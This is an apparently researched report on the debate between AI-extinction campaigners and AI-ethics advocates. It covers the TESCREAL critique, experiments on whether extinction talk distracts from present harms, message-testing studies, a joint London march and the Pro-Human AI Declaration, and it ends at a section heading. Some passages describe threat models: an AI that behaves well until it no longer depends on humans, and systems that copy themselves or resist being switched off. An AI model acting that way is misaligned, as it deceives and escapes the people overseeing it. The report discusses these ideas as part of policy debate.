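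TESCREAL is an acronym for seven overlapping movements, from transhumanism to longtermism, which Gebru and Torres trace back to twentieth-century eugenics in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). They argue that these movements' ideas inspired both the race to build artificial general intelligence and the warnings that it will kill everyone. They also argue that engineers can't properly test a system meant to do everything, and should build systems for defined tasks instead. Following that advice would rule out superintelligence about as firmly as ControlAI's proposed ban would.

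An idea's history doesn't determine whether it is true, though, and the fear of extinction doesn't depend on longtermism. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone within ten years has reason to worry about the eight billion people alive today.

### Companies and donors

The AI Now Institute, a research group, criticized the pause letter for what it left out about corporate power. According to AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*, managing director Sarah Myers West said that Google and Microsoft were poised to dominate the market, that creative workers might lose their jobs and that companies were overhyping their products. She thought talk of long-term risks distracted from enforcing the law now.

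The distrust grew in May 2023, when the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied that technology has been dangerous mostly because the people who control it use it to gather wealth and power. They argued that the executives who signed were best placed to use AI this way, and that the rules they proposed for future rogue AI would entrench them. An essay in Undark suggested another motive, since warning about a hypothetical threat costs a company far less than dealing with the harm its products already do.

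In *AI Safety on Whose Terms?*, a 2023 editorial in *Science*, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the former White House science adviser Alondra Nelson argued that no group of experts, least of all technologists alone, should decide which risks count and whose values a safe system should follow. This objection would hold even if extinction were likely, because someone would still have to decide who may build which systems, and on what conditions.

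*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, questions the idea that talk of extinction produces hype and investment. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT's success caused both the investment and the alarm. The paper also points out that companies show strong concern about immediate harms that could damage their brands.

The charge of self-interest also fits the executives better than the campaigners. Lazar and his co-authors wrote that industry leaders who really thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone should shut down their data centers immediately. PauseAI's members, who do fear this, march to the companies' offices to demand something similar.

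Advocates also have fair reason to distrust the campaigns' donors. The Musk Foundation gave the Future of Life Institute about $4.2 million in 2021 and was its largest listed donor, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Musk announced his own AI company in July 2023, and a six-month pause at the leading laboratories would have benefited a late entrant. AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit, argues in a position paper that longtermism and effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) receive outsized resources because they suit Silicon Valley's ambitions.

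Money can explain why an idea gets so much attention, but it is weak evidence of whether the idea is right. As with the organic food companies that paid for GM labeling campaigns, it is more useful to ask whether the donors' money changed the demand. For a group as short of money as PauseAI UK, having no donors is a more immediate danger than donors changing its demands.

### Is extinction a real possibility?

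*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, 2023) argues that AI almost certainly can't wipe out humanity, so any attention to the prospect is wasted, whoever funds it. When one species has wiped out another, the paper argues, it has done so by competing for resources, by hunting or overconsumption, or by changing the climate or habitat, and AI does none of these. AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, and a superintelligence would presumably understand that. It could do without people only if mines, factories, power plants and shipping were all automated, and each step toward that would give humans a chance to intervene.

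Richards and his three co-authors support some research on extinction but oppose making it a global priority, because governments can pass only a limited number of laws each year and researchers have limited time. They compare the fear of extinction to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss outweighs everything else, however unlikely it is. One of the four is a vice president at Google, which is some evidence against the theory that the industry wants people to worry about extinction.

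The argument for taking extinction risk seriously doesn't depend on an infinite loss. A one-in-1,000 chance of killing eight billion people means eight million expected deaths, which is more than enough to compete with other priorities. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on risk assessment, disputes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. Its title refers to the principle that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it.

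Extinction-focused writers also doubt that people would intervene when they had the chance. An AI system that understood it depended on humans might behave well until it no longer needed them, and competing companies might automate each step anyway.

Part of the 2023 case now looks weaker. Lazar and colleagues thought most signers of the May statement believed runaway AI was still distant and would need a scientific advance that nobody could predict, so more urgent harms should come first. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher warned of a greater than 10 per cent chance of human extinction within a decade, according to IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026). One researcher's estimate may be badly wrong, but it is hard to argue that a danger can wait when people building the technology think it could come within ten years.

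### An experiment on distraction

The claim that talk of extinction diverts attention is easier to test than the others. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments from 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and 1,500 British. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ only in content. Participants then answered questions about outcomes such as catastrophe, bias and job loss. The questions varied by experiment and covered how capable AI was of causing these outcomes, how likely they were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

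The extinction headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms, which participants rated as more likely than catastrophe whatever they had read. In the first experiment, the extinction headlines also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause present harms by 0.18 points, but this increase was not clearly repeated in the third.

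In the one result that went the other way, people in the second experiment who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference just missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. The third experiment found no such drop, and its figures make a drop of more than about a fifth of a point unlikely. But it recruited only Americans, while half the participants in the second were British, so nobody has checked whether the drop was real in Britain.

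Extinction-focused writers welcomed the study. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites it as evidence that fearing one AI danger usually doesn't make people worry less about another. That finding should reassure a coalition's recruiters, since a parent who hears about extinction at a meeting probably won't care less about chatbots afterward.

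The experiments don't test the stronger version of the complaint, which is about institutions. A survey respondent can rate every danger as serious, but a legislative committee has to choose which hearings to hold. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts what they found about individuals but says the effects on agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulators' attention remain an open question.

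Evidence from 2023 is mixed on whether talk of extinction drew institutions' attention and money away from present harms. At Britain's AI Safety Summit that November, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to catastrophe. But President Biden's executive order on AI, issued a few days earlier, also covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement. The Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, after $1 million over three years in 2021, so the pause letter evidently did not end its funding. None of this can show what ethics groups would have received if nobody had mentioned extinction.

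Some legislators agreed with the ethics advocates. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. Attention can also shift from extinction to immediate issues, and an extinction-focused group has more to fear from that shift.

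### Proposals for common ground

Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher proposed a truce in *Resolving the Battle of Short- vs. Long-Term AI Risks* (2023). They wanted people to assess each risk separately from the politics of risk, meaning who gains when one danger gets the attention. They warned that otherwise both short-term and long-term risks might go unmanaged.

Others looked for connections between the two kinds of risk. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that harms from existing AI can worsen other threats to humanity, even if nobody ever builds a superintelligence. If so, an extinction-focused group has its own reasons to work on some present harms. The paper offers this as a first step and doesn't estimate the size of the effects, so a group could use the argument to justify almost any campaign.

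In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh (2025) bases her argument on a review of 383 AI safety papers that she conducted with Balint Gyevnar. Only a very small fraction dealt explicitly with extinction, while about two-thirds proposed or tested practical ways to reduce risk. She recommends treating AI like aviation or medicine, with mandatory testing, published documentation and a confidential database of near misses. She expects this to make coalitions easier, because people who will never agree on the odds of extinction can agree that a financial model should resist manipulation.

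The two groups can probably work together on demands such as disclosure, but none of these measures would stop a company from training a more capable model. Kasirzadeh answers that aviation safety also improved step by step, as inspectors learned from failures. An extinction-focused campaigner would reply that aviation could learn from crashes because most people survived them.

### The London march

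In February 2026 the two camps marched together past the AI companies' offices. PauseAI UK organized the march with Pull the Plug, which Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion, had helped set up. Lurken told Transformer that both sides had good points and there was no need to play them off against each other. PauseAI UK's organizers said the two groups turned out in equal numbers, though one attendee guessed from the sign-ups that Pull the Plug had brought three times as many people as PauseAI. According to Real Media's *Pull the Plug*, two other groups also supported the march: Mad Youth Organise, which wants a tax on big technology companies to pay for mental health programs, and Black Sox, which works for global equity for Africa.

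The joint demands were broad. According to MLex, the coalition wanted AI to be "made safe, and democratically controlled by the public", and it wanted the government to back binding citizens' assemblies and carry out their decisions. In these assemblies, ordinary people, usually chosen by lot, hear evidence and reach a verdict. The assemblies were Pull the Plug's main demand. PauseAI's invitation and the partner list in its press release both presented the pause as PauseAI's demand alone. PauseAI asked the head of every AI company to support a pause in principle, provided that every other developer also paused and independent auditors verified this. An assembly might recommend a pause, but it might equally recommend better privacy rules and no limits on the laboratories.

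Some marchers meant something different from PauseAI when they called for a pause. Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), written by a volunteer, says the crowd wanted a pause long enough for people to decide together what they were building. That pause could end with a vote the following spring. PauseAI wants one that lasts until somebody knows how to build powerful AI safely, which could take decades.

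Neither camp absorbed the other at the march, but marchers from both complained afterward that the other side had taken over. A blogger, sayyesdono, wrote in *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts* that the "doomer" rhetoric amounted to advertising for AI and called it "the worst possible popular front". Another marcher, who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, heard a generic left-wing attack on big technology companies and wasn't sure he wanted to support it.

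The march ended in a church hall, where people sat at tables to discuss their fears and what to do about them. At one table, three people worried mostly about extinction and three mostly about other things. Another table reported that its members could all agree on only one thing, that people should be able to hide the AI button in apps like WhatsApp. The final summary put extinction first in a long list.

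Organizers and reporters did not name the best-known critics of extinction campaigns, such as DAIR, the AI Now Institute and AlgorithmWatch, among the groups that marched. Nor did they name any trade unions or parents' groups, or ControlAI, which focuses on extinction. This doesn't show that these groups boycotted the march, and DAIR and AI Now may be missing because they are based in the United States. But the ethics groups that did march were new activist groups, most of which had no part in the 2023 quarrel.

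### Where the camps stood by late 2026

The extinction-focused side grew more confident in its message. PauseAI UK presents itself as a movement about human-level and superhuman AI because it expects this to help it grow faster than groups concerned with existing harms. Its director, Joseph Miller, told Foot that only two people came to its first protest in 2023, and that the message suddenly caught on in September 2026. PauseAI UK still regards the joint march as a success, but it held its much larger November march under its own name.

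Pull the Plug's position changed less. Its *About Us* page describes the movement as neither anti-technology nor anti-AI, and includes a promise to set up its own citizens' assembly if the government won't. According to Mills, the group's December march with Extinction Rebellion called for state controls on AI and data center growth.

Researchers' hostility seems to have softened a little. AlgorithmWatch's position paper still attacks longtermism, but it accepts that society should also consider long-term risks from AI, which goes further than DAIR's 2023 reply. It objects to who sets the priorities and who funds them. An extinction-focused group can address that objection without changing its demands, by disclosing its donors and giving its partners a real say.

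## Should extinction-focused campaigners lead with deepfakes, children or jobs?

Many AI ethics advocates would like extinction-focused groups to talk less about extinction. Some people who also fear extinction give the same advice, but because they think the subject attracts too few people. They would talk to the public about layoffs, children or deepfakes first and bring up superintelligence later. Others in AI safety doubt that such a campaign would ever get to superintelligence, and at least one prominent critic thinks nobody should try to build a mass movement.

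### Starting with harms people already know

John Sherman runs GuardRail Now, a nonprofit that explains the danger of extinction to ordinary people. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, he said that campaigners "have to take side roads to get to the destination". He wants them to reach out to people who worry about their children, or about the data center behind the neighborhood school. Alex McCoy, who builds support on the left for the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that Congress will act on AI sooner or later, and that the organized constituencies that turn up will shape what it does. He said the people who fight hardest are those most hurt by a problem.

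Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, make the fullest case for leading with concrete harms. They give three psychological reasons. First, people push away reminders of their own death. Second, people underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast of AI that rapidly improves itself sounds like fiction. Third, people pay more attention to things they can connect with their own lives, and parents can imagine a child confiding in a chatbot more easily than they can imagine a superintelligence. Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that they have no direct experimental evidence of the three mechanisms in messages about AI.

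The nuclear freeze campaign seems to count against them, since it warned of the end of the world and won the support of most Americans. They answer a similar objection, about the 1983 television film *The Day After*, by pointing out that nuclear war was not abstract to its viewers. Viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and millions remembered bombed cities. If that is right, a serious AI accident would make extinction much easier to campaign on, and the best opening message in 2025 may not be the best a few years later.

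Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about present harms will lead to laws, such as compulsory testing before release, that also help prevent catastrophe. But they concede that the campaign might get no further than age limits for chatbots. A pause group that had spent three years recruiting parents would then have thousands of members whose demands had already been met.

### What the message tests found

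On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans. The messages covered six themes, with three each on jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction, and extinction. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Respondents saw each message about 3.3 times on average, alongside different messages. A theme scores well if people choose its messages as most compelling more often than as least compelling.

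Of the six themes, jobs came first, children second and extinction last. Extinction was last or second-to-last for most groups in the sample, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

The lowest-ranked message might still recruit plenty of people. Three messages are also very few to judge a theme by. A single message about an AI therapist, which described someone losing their grip on reality, lowered the ranking of the whole mental health theme. Without it, people chose the mental health messages as best and worst about equally often. The jobs result also needs a caveat, because people in focus groups who worried about their jobs rarely connected the worry with politics and tended to think it was up to them to retrain.

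Social Change Lab, a British research group that studies protest movements, released a preregistered randomized trial in March 2026 that tested 11 arguments about AI on 3,467 British adults. The lab measured how willing people were to act after reading. According to its account in Waging Nonviolence, a magazine about protest, the arguments about environmental damage did best and those about extinction did worst. Anger was more closely associated with willingness to act than fear or anxiety was. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence of willingness to act than a stated intention.

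| | Trippenbach and colleagues | Social Change Lab |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,063 Americans | 3,467 British adults |
| What they did | Chose the most and least compelling of four messages, 15 times | Read about a harm, reported willingness to act, could sign a petition |
| Best result | Jobs, then children | Environment (100 on the trial's index) |
| Jobs | First of six | 58 |
| Relationships with AI | Not a separate theme | 38 |
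| Extinction | Last of six | Last of 11 (14) |

The index compares arguments with one another, so a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14 per cent of readers would act. The two tests had similar results for extinction but different results for jobs, perhaps because the British trial's questions were more directly about action. The American test also had no environmental theme, and the British trial had no argument about children and AI companions. Nobody has compared the two strongest candidates, data centers and children, in one study.

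The British result may partly reflect how easy it is to do something about a data center, which needs permits that local officials can refuse. Social Change Lab also has a funder with a stake in the subject. Its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, lists the Climate Emergency Fund among the lab's recent donors. Over a third of what that fund gave out in 2026 went to campaigners working on AI and data centers, according to Waging Nonviolence. The lab registered its plan in advance, which makes it harder to skew the results toward a donor's interest, and nothing suggests that it skewed them. The lab also warned in the proposal that messages that work in a controlled setting may not mobilize anyone outside it.

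The argument that had come last in both research groups' tests brought PauseAI's British branch a surge of sign-ups in September 2026. The tests measured opinion in particular months, and this kind of opinion changes with the news.

A message's subject is also hard to separate from how vivid it is. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read stories about AI risks. Stories with identifiable victims raised concern more than stories with statistics. Extinction has no victims to name yet, so some of its disadvantage may come from the way campaigners describe it. But Trippenbach and colleagues found plain statements of risk about jobs and children more effective than emotional storytelling, so a more vivid extinction message might not do better.

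People who rank extinction last among AI risks don't necessarily dismiss it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a July 2023 poll of 1,001 American voters in which 70 per cent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. But agreeing with a poll statement takes little effort, and a movement needs people who will give up their time.

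### Keeping extinction in front

An organizer in PauseAI's international network used to think much as Sherman does. He expected that people who joined for any reason would eventually accept the extinction argument, as people who go vegan for the environment often come to care about animals. After about a year he changed his mind. His group had persuaded the organizers of "Artists Against Generative AI", a Facebook group with 80,000 members, to share PauseAI's material, but this drew no response. Media campaigns about copyright also drew little attention. He decided that extinction should be at the front of everything PauseAI did, even when the immediate subject was something else. When members protested against Google DeepMind for breaking safety commitments it had made at the 2024 Seoul summit, their signs, speeches and comic skit all gave extinction as a main reason to care.

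One failed appeal to one group doesn't prove much, and the organizer admitted he didn't know why it failed. Many of the 80,000 may have been inactive or had their own campaigns to support. Still, the message tests leave open whether people who find a message about jobs or art persuasive would join PauseAI over it when a union or an artists' association is already working on the problem.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reached a similar view in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, part of the book's online supplement, Soares reports that elected officials respond better to frank talk about superintelligence than to substitutes such as deepfakes. He recalls a dinner where other guests raised the danger of terrorists using AI, and an elected official replied that he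 was more worried about self-improving AI that could wipe everyone out, perhaps within three years.

People who accept dinner invitations from Soares are probably more open to his ideas than the average voter, and politicians risk little by agreeing with him in private. Two of his other arguments don't depend on how people receive the message. The remedies for deepfakes or chatbot harm would not stop a company from building superintelligence, and there may be no time to introduce people to that topic gradually through easier ones.

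*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, an essay on a forum for AI safety researchers, argues that campaigners can lose credibility by commenting on issues such as housing or the Middle East. It imagines an astronomer who discovers that an asteroid may hit the Earth in 2035 and then spends her spare time posting about zoning reform, until people start to doubt the asteroid. The essay does not object to talking about jobs or children, but the same doubt could arise about a group that claims everyone may die and spends most of its time on chatbot rules. The essay also argues that activists helped opponents turn climate change into a partisan issue by commenting on every cause. One reader replied that the AI safety movement had made a mistake by keeping its distance from the left, whose suspicion of companies might have stopped researchers from joining the AI laboratories.

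Campaigners who lead with extinction struggle to draw large numbers of people. In March 2026, a march in San Francisco against the race to build AI drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, Transformer reported. The extinction message also repels potential allies who think the argument is false, including many ethics advocates. PauseAI's growth since September suggests that the message can attract a crowd when events make it believable, but campaigners can't control when those events happen.

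### Building no movement at all

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, written shortly before Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out, Anton Leicht argues that the whole effort is a mistake. He says most people who want AI regulated are not motivated by theories about losing control of machines. A popular movement would therefore have to draw on fear for jobs, dislike of big technology companies, and concern for the environment. Its leaders would then have to keep these people focused on AI safety, and Leicht sees two reasons why they would fail.

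Safety advocates keep changing their demands because the technology moves quickly, and a demand that makes sense one year can be useless the next. Leicht cites a pause at the level of GPT-4 and rules that begin when a training run uses 10^25 calculations, both of which he considered unworkable by 2025. A small group of experts can replace an old demand with a new one, but ordinary members who have marched for the old one may see the change as a betrayal.

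Members also cannot tell whether they are winning, because nobody can observe the probability of extinction. Road-safety campaigners could track the number of deaths, so they could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits without losing sight of their goal. Some apparent victories over AI companies might even raise the risk of extinction, for example if the companies stopped releasing their most advanced models but kept using them internally.

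Leicht expects a movement in this position to drift toward causes that are more popular and easier to explain, such as opposition to corporations, algorithmic bias and AI's environmental harm. Politicians could then satisfy the demand for "AI regulation" with laws that do little for safety. He calls this capture. The movement would be absorbed without any deal between organizations, because its goal would change as its membership did.

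Leicht also thinks a movement would damage the support that AI safety already has. He argues that politicians take public worry seriously because it looks spontaneous, and would discount it if they learned that wealthy donors had organized it. Opponents already make this charge. *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, an article in the partisan newsletter The Dossier, calls Humans First a vehicle for effective altruists disguised as a grassroots group. The article is hostile and its factual claims need checking elsewhere, but it is the kind of attack Leicht predicted.

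Experts would also suffer for campaigners' excesses, in his view. In April 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who, according to Transformer, had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack. Judging by September's sign-ups, the attack doesn't seem to have stopped people from joining, though lawmakers may remember it for longer.

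Leicht admires the Brexit campaign for uniting people with very different motives behind a single demand, and says AI safety has nothing comparable. This is the weakest step in his argument, because "Don't build superintelligence" is just as simple a demand and doesn't go out of date when the technology changes. A treaty to enforce it would need thresholds that experts revise, but people can march for a treaty without following the revisions. Members could also monitor a pause by watching whether the laboratories stop training larger models.

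Leicht's warning applies more strongly to the approach Sherman and McCoy recommend. A movement recruited on jobs and data centers would consist mostly of people who care about those issues, and Leicht describes fairly exactly how its goal would change. McCoy answers that AI safety's supporters can't avoid politics by staying out of mass politics, because Congress will legislate with or without them. Trippenbach and colleagues agree with Leicht that a movement devoted narrowly to AI safety would be a mistake, but they still think policymakers won't act against the industry unless the public pushes them. Leicht prefers small groups that each speak for one constituency. He conceded to Transformer that he had no solution to the knowledge gap between people in the field and everyone else.

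### Different messages for different audiences

Campaigners could also open with different messages for different audiences, and the American message test gives some support to this. People over 65 responded most to children and jobs, those aged 25 to 34 to inequality, and those aged 35 to 44 were more receptive than others to mental health. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. From a separate survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, Trippenbach and colleagues identified two groups as especially easy to mobilize, which they call Tech-Positive Urbanites and World Guardians. Tech-Positive Urbanites use AI a lot and fear for their own jobs, while World Guardians feel fairly secure at work and worry about future generations.

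A group can also keep its message about extinction but have different people deliver it. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week program, trains people with existing online audiences to talk about AI risk. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described an event in Berkeley where creators who usually make videos about romance novels, climate change or tech tips learned how to tell their followers that AI could wipe out humanity. Sherman wants to do this on a larger scale, with regular people speaking in their own communities.

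*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* recommends something similar for political parties, with champions on both sides and reasons that each side already finds natural. This frame extension is harmless as long as the different reasons all lead to the same demand.

It is less clear whether one demand can suit all the audiences. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports that people in an earlier round of its research supported six policies whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. This is encouraging because campaigners don't have to convert anyone before asking for help. The six policies were government testing of AI systems, reports of dangerous incidents, a "kill switch" for emergencies, tighter export controls on chips, freedom for states to legislate if Congress doesn't, and more say for citizens over data centers. None of them is a pause, so the result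 shows only that different audiences can agree on the lower and middle rungs of the ladder of demands.

Messages meant for one audience also reach others. A parent who joined because of chatbots can easily find the group's speech to AI researchers, and opponents have reason to send it to her. Tailored messages therefore work best when the group would be content for every audience to read them.

### ControlAI's change of campaign

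ControlAI has tried leading with present harms and leading with extinction. Gabriel Alfour, who devised the group's present strategy, writes in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (2026) that it started with short campaigns to get its funding going, one each on Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the European Union's AI Act, and deepfakes. They covered extinction along with many other things. The deepfake campaign warned that anyone could imitate a person with one photograph or ten seconds of audio, and it pressed for new rules.

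ControlAI then raised money for a long campaign on superintelligence. Conventional advocacy gave unclear results, so around the start of 2025 it turned to its Direct Institutional Plan. Its staff send cold emails to legislators, brief them in person about extinction, and ask them to publicly support binding regulation. Other policy experts had advised the group to stick to "current issues" because politicians would not listen to talk of extinction. By February 2026, ControlAI had briefed more than 150 lawmakers in Britain, and 112 had backed the campaign. The House of Lords held two debates in January 2026, one on extinction from AI and one on a possible international moratorium on superintelligence. Alfour concludes that the experts were wrong and that most politicians had never heard the argument before.

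A reader who went through the list of supporters counted only 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons. The rest sat in the Lords or in the Welsh, Scottish and Northern Irish assemblies. He looked up five of the MPs and found that one had given a speech about superintelligence, while the others had said nothing about AI or had spoken about deepfakes and data centers. Another reader argued that signing a statement is easy, and that legislators will pass a law that costs companies a lot of money only if they believe the reasons for it. The skeptics are right that 35 signatures are a long way from a law. But the advice ControlAI rejected was that politicians would refuse to listen, and 112 of them signed.

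ControlAI moved from deepfakes to extinction, whereas the campaign against GM food moved toward smaller demands. ControlAI's experience shows that a group can begin with a present harm and still reach its main concern. The change was easier for ControlAI than it would be for a mass organization, because it had a small staff and no large membership that had joined to fight deepfakes. It also had new funding for its work on extinction. Alfour treats the deepfake campaign as an example of the detours that AI safety groups take to avoid talking about extinction, and doesn't claim that it prepared the ground for the later campaign.

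### Is it dishonest?

Soares's first objection is about honesty. He argues that people are good at noticing when someone is being disingenuous, and that arguments about a problem the speaker considers minor tend to sound slightly wrong. Listeners then decide that the speaker is confused or hiding something, and in either case not a good ally.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where Alfour published his account, replied that ControlAI's deepfake material was misleading and its statistics cherry-picked. He also guessed that the group had acted in bad faith, because its real purpose was probably to slow AI down. Alfour denied that the campaign was misleading. He said most people find fake pornography of real people abhorrent and would think it a moral priority even if they had never heard of extinction risk. But Alfour is now strict about candor himself, and says many people consider it dishonest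 for someone who believes in extinction risk to work on AI policy without making that belief abundantly clear.

Critics made a similar charge against Gary Hirshberg, who said his campaign for GM labels was not a campaign against GM food. The charge is fairer in some cases than in others. A campaigner who exaggerates a harm because it polls well is misleading people, and so is one who hides a campaign's purpose from its volunteers, even if every sentence on the leaflet is true. But people can sincerely fear two things and start with the one their listener already understands. PauseAI UK's organizers regard job loss as serious in itself, and Sherman tells reporters that extinction is his primary concern.

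Trippenbach and colleagues published their strategy openly, but a parent who signs a petition about chatbots is unlikely to have read it. She would probably want to know that the organizers' larger aim is to stop the development of superintelligence, which the petition could say in one sentence. Saying so may lose a few signatures, but it also removes the most damaging thing an opponent could reveal later.

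### Do recruits come round?

Leading with present harms works for an extinction-focused group only if enough of the people it attracts later come to support a frontier demand. Almost nobody has measured whether they do. The PauseAI organizer who compared his recruits with vegans had no figures for those recruits. The artists never responded, so his experience can't show whether they would have changed their minds. Partners in the Wisconsin network of unions and environmental groups did take up one another's causes, but over the course of ten years. No one has reported whether anybody changed sides at the mixed tables after the London march.

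In a small pilot experiment, Noah Wilson found that people's views can shift quickly without any preparation. After participants spent an average of three minutes with material about AI's catastrophic risks, 79 per cent said they were more concerned about those risks and 80 per cent said they were more supportive of federal regulation. People who have just read something alarming tend to report that it affected them, and Wilson's figures don't show whether the concern lasted or led anyone to join a group. If the effect holds up, it weakens the case for leading with other subjects.

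Social Change Lab's index is not quite a head count, but suppose it were. The same effort would then recruit 100 people with the environmental argument, 58 with jobs and 14 with extinction. If everyone who joined over extinction supported a pause, the environmental argument would produce more supporters of a pause than the extinction argument only if more than 14 per cent of its recruits came to support one. For jobs, the threshold would be about 24 per cent (14 out of 58).

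Those thresholds are low, and Sherman might reasonably expect to exceed them. But if 20 of the 100 environmental recruits came to support a pause, the group would have only six more supporters of a pause than it would have gained by talking about extinction, along with 80 members who had joined for something else. Those 80 would decide strategy if members vote on it, and even without a vote they could stop coming when the subject changes. Recruiting this way gains the group a few supporters for its frontier demand but exposes it to most of the risk of capture that Leicht describes.

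PauseAI UK could learn more than any survey has by asking each person who signed up in September 2026 what brought them, then checking a year later which of them still march for a pause.

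## Have unions, parents' groups and data-center opponents adopted frontier demands?

Nobody has tracked whether individual recruits come to support a pause, but organizations' positions are easier to trace through the statements they sign, the campaign pages they publish and the bills they lobby for. By early December 2026, the president of one of America's largest unions and a leading opponent of data centers had both asked the government to restrain frontier AI itself. Most of their organizations' public work still concerned classrooms and data centers.

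### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

On 4 March 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which had published the pause letter of 2023, announced a list of 33 principles called the Pro-Human AI Declaration. The coalition wrote it during several in-person workshops and ratified it in New Orleans (Hardin 2026, *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*). The supporters included the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, an arm of the main federation of American unions. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, also signed, as did Parents RISE! and the consumer group Public Citizen. By December, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) listed 908 people and 313 organizations, including Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, which had criticized the pause letter three years earlier.

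| Subject | Wording in the Declaration |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Prohibited until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in" |
| Self-improving AI | No designs that let a system copy itself, "autonomously self-improve", prevent people from switching it off, or control weapons of mass destruction |
| Children | "Companies must not be allowed to exploit children or undermine their wellbeing" through emotional attachment |
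| Work | Decisions about AI's role in transforming work "require democratic support, not unilateral corporate or government decree" |
| Corporate power | No monopolies or bailouts, and AI companies must not have "undue influence" over the rules that govern them |

Frontier demands are very well represented in the written principles. Besides the two in the table, a third principle requires independent review before anyone develops a highly autonomous system that people might not be able to control, which is close to requiring a license before training. Two clauses cover work, one about democratic support and the other about sharing prosperity.

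The AFL-CIO Tech Institute attached its own statement, in which it supports "the spirit of" the principles but adds that work must be central to any debate on AI policy. It lists eight things that governments should do, including strengthening bargaining rights, limiting harmful uses of AI in the workplace, protecting copyright and giving workers a say in AI research. None of the eight concerns superintelligence. The institute also urges people to recognize the technology's limits and not to treat its adoption as inevitable, which is nearly the opposite of fearing that it will become too capable.

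The Declaration's preamble uses the phrase "race to replace" to unite the camps. According to the preamble, AI first replaces people as counselors, caregivers and companions, then in most jobs and decisions, and an influential fringe would like to replace humanity itself. The word "replace" can cover the worries of parents, workers and people who fear extinction. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies accused Silicon Valley and the federal government of a "transhumanist project to supplant the human person and our families". In 2023, Timnit Gebru and her co-authors had linked the Future of Life Institute itself to such a project. The institute has broadened its framing much as the suffragists did, and the Declaration still includes its demand.

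But signing does not commit anyone to campaign for a particular principle. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, signed a document that calls for prohibiting superintelligence, so endorsing that clause evidently does not require a signer to change much. The 33 principles are also easier to split up than a demand to slow AI down, since almost any AI law would give some signers part of what they wanted.

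Some signers already agreed with the frontier clause. Steve Bannon, Susan Rice and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio had all signed the institute's separate call for a prohibition on superintelligence. In 2023 Public Citizen's Robert Weissman asked for a moratorium on the release of new generative AI, Common Dreams reported. By December 2025, in testimony to a House committee, Public Citizen (2025) was stressing harms that were "no longer speculative", such as deepfakes in elections, automated discrimination and fraud. Its signature three months later may have reflected its 2023 views more than the coalition's influence.

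There is little public sign that any union or family group lobbied for the superintelligence clause in the six months after New Orleans. In the institute's own poll of 1,004 likely voters, 69 per cent wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe and 73 per cent wanted children protected from manipulative AI, which suggests that unpopularity does not explain the apparent lack of lobbying.

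### The teachers' union

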